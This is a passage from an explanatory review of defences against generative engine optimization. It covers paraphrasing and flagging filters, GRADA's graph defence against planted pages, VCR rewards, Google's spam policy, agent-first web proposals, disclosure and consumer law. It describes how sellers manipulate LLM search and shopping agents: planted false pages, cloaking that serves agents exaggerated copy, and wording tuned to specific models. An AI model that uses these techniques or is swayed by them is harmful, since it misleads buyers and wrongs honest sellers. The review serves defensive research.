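Yu and colleagues report that 4.0% of honest listings lost a top-three place because of paraphrasing and 4.5% because of shortening, but these percentages include the many listings that weren't in the top three to begin with. The 120 queries have only 360 top-three places, so at least 12% of the honest sellers who held one lost it with paraphrasing, and at least 13% with shortening. The same calculation gives about 2% for flagging.

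Flagging worked much less well on ordinary GEO rewrites. It caught 70% of those with invented quotations, but only 13% of those with added sources and under 3% of those with added statistics or an authoritative tone. Nimase's judge caught far more of the statistics, but its task was different and its false-positive rate was higher. Neither judge checked whether a number was true. Of the 51 manipulative rewrites that reached the top three, paraphrasing blocked 35 and flagging only 10. However, paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of 44 listings that had got there through legitimate style changes, while flagging pushed out none.

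One of the paper's authors is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses the system. The same small OpenAI model wrote the manipulative text, ranked the products and judged the listings, which may have made the manipulation easier to recognize. Using a larger OpenAI model as the judge gave similar results, but the researchers didn't try another company's model.

Martinez warns that strict filters may penalize small publishers that describe their products legitimately, while lax filters favour companies that can publish in bulk. A well-known headphone brand can keep its listing plain because magazines have already praised its products. A new maker without that coverage has to use its page to mention its certificate, its test results and how it compares with a famous rival. A filter could mistake this for manipulation, and a small firm has fewer people to handle an appeal. Neither study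 compares errors for large and small sellers. A marketplace could make that comparison with its own records.

### Comparing pages with one another

Another kind of filter checks whether a page fits with the other pages the engine found. In Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, the defence targets planted pages that closely match the user's question but have little in common with genuine sources. It links every pair of retrieved pages with a weight:

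$$w_{ij} = \max\{\mathrm{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\mathrm{sim}(i,q) + \mathrm{sim}(j,q)],\; 0\}$$

Here sim(*i*, *j*) measures how similar two pages are, sim(*i*, *q*) measures how closely a page matches the question, and *α* sets the penalty for matching the question too closely. The system then passes scores along these links, much as PageRank does, so a page scores well if it resembles other well-connected pages. It retrieves ten pages and gives the model the best five.

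The researchers planted one false page for each question. GPT-3.5 repeated the false answer from one kind of planted page for 55.7% of questions from real Google searches, and the defence reduced this to 3%. In their summary, the researchers claim reductions of up to 80%, although some individual results, including this one, are larger. On questions that required facts from several pages, versions of the defence without the penalty for matching the question reduced the same attack's success by only about 10%.

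Zheng and colleagues tested false answers to factual questions, so the results may not apply to sales copy. The method also assumes that planted pages are a minority. If a headphone maker and its agency filled most of the results with pages repeating one claim, those pages would support one another, and an independent test that contradicted them might look like the outlier. A page titled "Best over-ear headphones under $150" could also lose points for matching the question closely, even if an honest reviewer wrote it.

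### Rewarding facts as well as penalizing manipulation

A filter gives sellers a reason to avoid detection but no reason to write better pages. Hu's model, described earlier, also suggests that partly reducing manipulation's success rate can make it more tempting. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, propose that engines also reward useful edits. They model this as a repeated game. In each round, the seller sees the engine's current defence and rewrites its page, then the engine compares the two versions and adjusts.

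In their mathematical model, penalties alone may fail. If useful pages tend to share features with manipulative ones, such as clear headings and confident claims, penalizing those features also pushes down good pages. The engine then does best to weaken the penalty and, beyond a certain point, to drop it.

Their system, VCR (verifiable-content rewards), gives each page a suspicion score and subtracts a credit for supported facts:

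$$s = m\,\Delta - \lambda \min(c_{\max},\; c\,n)$$

The engine infers the seller's rewriting habits from earlier edits. In the formula, *m* is how closely the page matches those habits, from 0 to 1, *Δ* is the size of the recent edit, and *n* is the number of supported facts that the rewrite made more prominent. Each fact adds a credit of *c*, up to a maximum of *c*<sub>max</sub>, and *λ* sets the strength of the reward. The engine puts pages with lower scores earlier in the model's context and warns the model about the inferred habits, but removes nothing.

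Suppose a headphone maker rewrites half its page, so *Δ* is 0.5, and the new text matches the suspicious habits with a strength of 0.8. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the rewrite also moves the battery life, weight and price to the top of the page, and each fact subtracts 0.1, the score falls to 0.1. Adding "industry-leading" would not subtract anything.

A fact counts as supported if it appeared on the original page. The system therefore can't detect false claims in the original, and a false 40-hour claim that had always been there could receive credit. A new battery test would receive none at first, because the old page didn't mention it. The published algorithm also neither penalizes nor credits a page with no recorded edits, so a seller might avoid the penalty by putting its sales copy at a new address.

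Xu and colleagues compared VCR with three ordinary defences: warning the model about suspicious pages, removing those pages, and deleting typical GEO phrases. They simulated nine settings, combining three sets of questions with three engines, and used AutoGEO as the main seller. The table shows how much of the rewritten pages' visibility VCR removed, how their final visibility compared with that of the unedited pages, and the sum of the two, called "Net". The last column gives the highest Net of any ordinary defence. All values are in percentage points.

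| Questions | Engine | Removed | Change from unedited | Net | Best ordinary Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.4 | +2.2 | 16.6 | 0.7 |
| General | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | −3.3 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Research | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.0 | −1.7 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 10.9 | −1.2 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| General | GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | −4.7 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
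| Research | GPT-4o-mini | 5.0 | −1.7 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Shopping | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 | −3.5 | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| General | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 | −4.8 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Research | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.0 | −1.7 | 20.3 | 0.9 |

VCR had the highest Net in every setting, by an average of 12.1 points, but in eight of the nine settings the pages ended up slightly less visible than before any rewriting. Xu and colleagues call this a win for both sides. They count any change within five points as no real change, though two of the losses come close to that limit.

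Net is also a poor measure of a defence, because a defence that exactly undoes a manipulation can score worse than no defence at all. Suppose a page supplies 20% of an answer, a rewrite raises its share to 24%, and a defence brings it back to 20%. The defence has removed 16.7% of the rewritten page's visibility and left no gain over the original, so its Net is 16.7. Without the defence, no visibility is removed, but the page remains 20% more visible than before the rewrite, so Net is 20.

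A defence also can't score well if the rewrites it is tested against don't raise visibility. If the published formulas hold for the averages in the table, rewriting raised visibility in VCR's shopping test with Gemini by about 19% before VCR was applied, but by less than 1% before the warning-only defence was applied. Part of VCR's lead may therefore come from having a larger gain to reverse.

The separate results are more useful. In eight of the nine settings, removing suspicious pages left sellers 6% to 86% less visible than before any rewriting, while VCR never reduced their visibility by more than 5%. Language models rated the documents rewritten under VCR slightly higher, at an average of 0.760 out of 1, against 0.741 for the best ordinary defence. The engine's answers scored 0.520 under VCR and 0.515 under the best ordinary defence, a difference users might not notice.

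Sellers tried to exploit the credit. When the researchers removed the penalty, Net became negative as sellers collected credits without improving the outcome. When the engine checked facts against a "support page" that the seller had created, it missed many unsupported claims. Any engine that treats agreement between websites as proof could be fooled in the same way, since an agency can write both the claim and its source. Telling sellers the exact rule reduced VCR's Net but left it well above the warning-only defence's.

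### How Google's spam rules apply to AI answers

Google's spam policy covers "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". It has explicitly mentioned AI answers since 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policy also applies to Google's own websites.

Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into AI answers. A site that breaks the rules can become ineligible for search results altogether, a much stronger deterrent than losing one citation.

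It is harder to decide what counts as manipulation. Germain's hot dog page was plainly deceptive, but Shopify publishes its lists openly under its own name. Still, when a company publishes 60 versions of much the same list, Google could reasonably infer that it wrote them to influence rankings. Google would miss most such lists if it acted only on false statements, but treating every self-published comparison as spam would also punish companies that compare their products fairly.

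Search Engine Roundtable reported on 26 June 2026 that Google had finished rolling out a spam update. The update shows that Google was still changing its enforcement, but not whether self-published rankings became less common in its AI answers. Researchers could test this by asking the same set of "best" questions many times before and after such an update and counting the citations to vendors' own lists. Even if enforcement worked, a list that disappeared from Google's AI Overviews could still influence ChatGPT.

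### Pages and lists designed for agents

Some of these problems arise because agents read pages written to attract people. Bandara and colleagues propose an agent-first web, in which a website would serve people and agents separately. An agent would send the site its name, its purpose and its user's status (anonymous or subscriber). The site would publish its terms in a file called agents.txt, which might allow personal agents a certain amount of text per day and require AI developers to buy a licence to train on the site's content. The same address would return an ordinary page to a browser and a compact version to an agent.

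This would work over existing web connections, and sites that ignored the new information would behave as they do now. To stop crawlers from impersonating a shopper's agent, companies that run agents would sign their requests, and websites would check the signatures against a public registry. A subscriber's agent could also read whatever the subscriber has paid for. This might help headphone buyers by letting their agents consult paid product tests that are closed to ordinary crawlers.

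The proposal could also make manipulation easier. Bandara and colleagues intend both versions of a page to have the same content, but a dishonest shop could show people a fair description and give agents an exaggerated one. In web search, this is called cloaking. People would be less likely to notice it here because they would rarely open the version made for agents. An engine could deter it by occasionally fetching both versions and comparing their prices and claims.

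An agent that tells a shop which model it runs on creates another risk. In the pricing tests described earlier, the same best-seller claim was worth much more with GPT-4o than with Claude Sonnet, so a shop that knew the model could use the claim on the models it influenced most. Agents could avoid this by stating their purpose and access rights without naming the model, but websites would then find it harder to trace abuse.

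Marketplaces could also supply verified product data. A marketplace knows how many people bought a pair of headphones and how many returned it, so it could provide those figures and remove sellers' popularity claims. In the tool experiments, separate fields for each tool's limits also reduced the effect of praise on the smaller model. For battery life, the marketplace would need a testing laboratory or a penalty for false figures, and comfort can't be verified because it has no single correct value. Verification could also keep out new makers if they had to pay for tests that only large brands can readily afford.

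If a shop shuffled its products for each visit, no seller would have a permanent advantage from the top position, and equally good products would sell about equally often in the long run. This would be fairer to sellers, but each buyer would still get a product chosen partly for its position. Nimase and colleagues dealt with this by ranking each list ten times and taking the median, which requires ten model calls instead of one.

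Shuffling also discards useful information when the original order reflects quality, and it could undo other defences such as VCR, which works by moving better-supported pages up. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the same information without reordering the pages, the benefit disappeared. A marketplace could instead shuffle only within groups of products that suit the request about equally well, though a shop that sells its top positions would have a financial reason not to.

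### Disclosure and audits

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that better filters won't be enough because much commercial influence works through accurate text. An article may give correct facts about a pair of headphones without saying that the maker paid for it. If an AI answer repeats those facts, the user may take them for neutral advice. Wen and colleagues want AI answers to disclose such ties, outsiders to audit the answers, and people to be able to challenge them.

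They call this last quality contestability, meaning that people can understand and dispute how the system chose its recommendations. They suggest a short "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows an answer based on different evidence, because citations show which pages the engine used but not which ones it passed over. Under their proposal, regulators would also require companies to explain in general terms how pages become eligible and how the engine selects them, without publishing the details that manipulators would want.

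Under one proposal for disclosure, the engine would label sources that carry a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link or a sponsored-content tag. The label would appear only if the source was in the model's context or supported an important claim in the answer. The proposal favours unambiguous signals because too many false labels could harm legitimate sellers and teach users to ignore the warnings. It also calls for experiments on whether users understand the labels, since people may trust labelled content less even when it is true.

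But this mainly labels sellers who already disclose their interests. A paid article without a sponsorship tag would get no label. Wen and colleagues recognize that sellers have an incentive to hide their influence, and propose that platforms demote or exclude sources that do, but someone would first have to discover the payment. A ranking that a company publishes on its own site might not trigger a label either, because no advertising payment is involved. An engine could identify many of these rankings by checking whether the site's owner makes the recommended product.

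Outside audits could track these effects. Wen and colleagues suggest asking several engines the same questions daily for two weeks and then weekly, and recording which brands and websites appear. They put the cost at roughly $50 to $300, but that mainly covers searches. They estimate that 30,000 searches with answers written by GPT-5.4 would cost $975, which a university or consumer group could still afford.

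In a demonstration, OpenAI and Gemini models answered 30 questions, each in two wordings. Rewording changed the set of cited websites for all 30 questions with the Gemini models, but for only 13.3% with GPT-4o. The paper presents this as evidence that small changes can redirect a lot of attention. The test did not measure how much the citations changed when the same question was asked twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A full audit would need such repeats.

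### Whether consumer law reaches text written for machines

Wen and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already requires companies to label paid advertisements clearly. They want policymakers to extend this requirement to AI answers and to state that undisclosed commercial influence in those answers can be deceptive marketing. Such a rule could apply to the engine, the seller or both. Their duties could reasonably differ, because a seller knows whether it paid for an article, while an engine may have access only to the finished page.

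Consumer law already covers some of this conduct. In the US, the FTC judges deception by its likely effect on a reasonable consumer. Its 2024 rule bans fake reviews and forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. EU law prohibits fake reviews and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results, and the UK has explicitly banned fake reviews since April 2025. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law prohibits false or misleading commercial promotion.

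These rules mostly concern people who are misled, so the easiest cases to bring would be those where an agent repeats a false claim to a person. If a maker invents a 40-hour battery life and ChatGPT repeats it to a shopper, the shopper has been misled even though a machine read the listing first. A list a company openly publishes on its own site is harder to attack as a fake independent review, but it becomes misleading if the AI answer leaves out who wrote it. The company could then argue that the omission was the engine's fault.

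The hardest case is text that changes an agent's choice without giving the buyer false information. A seller might state a true return rate in wording that a particular model overvalues, or give the agent a long sales argument that no person sees. The buyer may end up with a worse product without having read anything misleading. A court or regulator would have to decide whether influencing the buyer's agent counts as misleading the buyer. If the seller hid the text from people, that would be useful evidence of intent.

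Wen and colleagues cite a case from China that the OECD's AI incident monitor recorded in March 2026. Language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products after a GEO campaign planted material for them to find. An investigator would need both the page as the agent saw it and the answer the buyer received to prove such a case. Both can change within a day. Engines could help by keeping records of the sources behind each recommendation.

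Regulators can also test systems before a dispute arises. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test AI systems under supervision, and Britain's medicines regulator runs a similar programme for medical AI. Wen and colleagues suggest adapting these so that researchers could send controlled queries to an engine and receive summary data on which sites were eligible. An auditor could then check whether an answer left out an independent headphone review because the engine never found it, or because the engine found it but used the maker's page instead.
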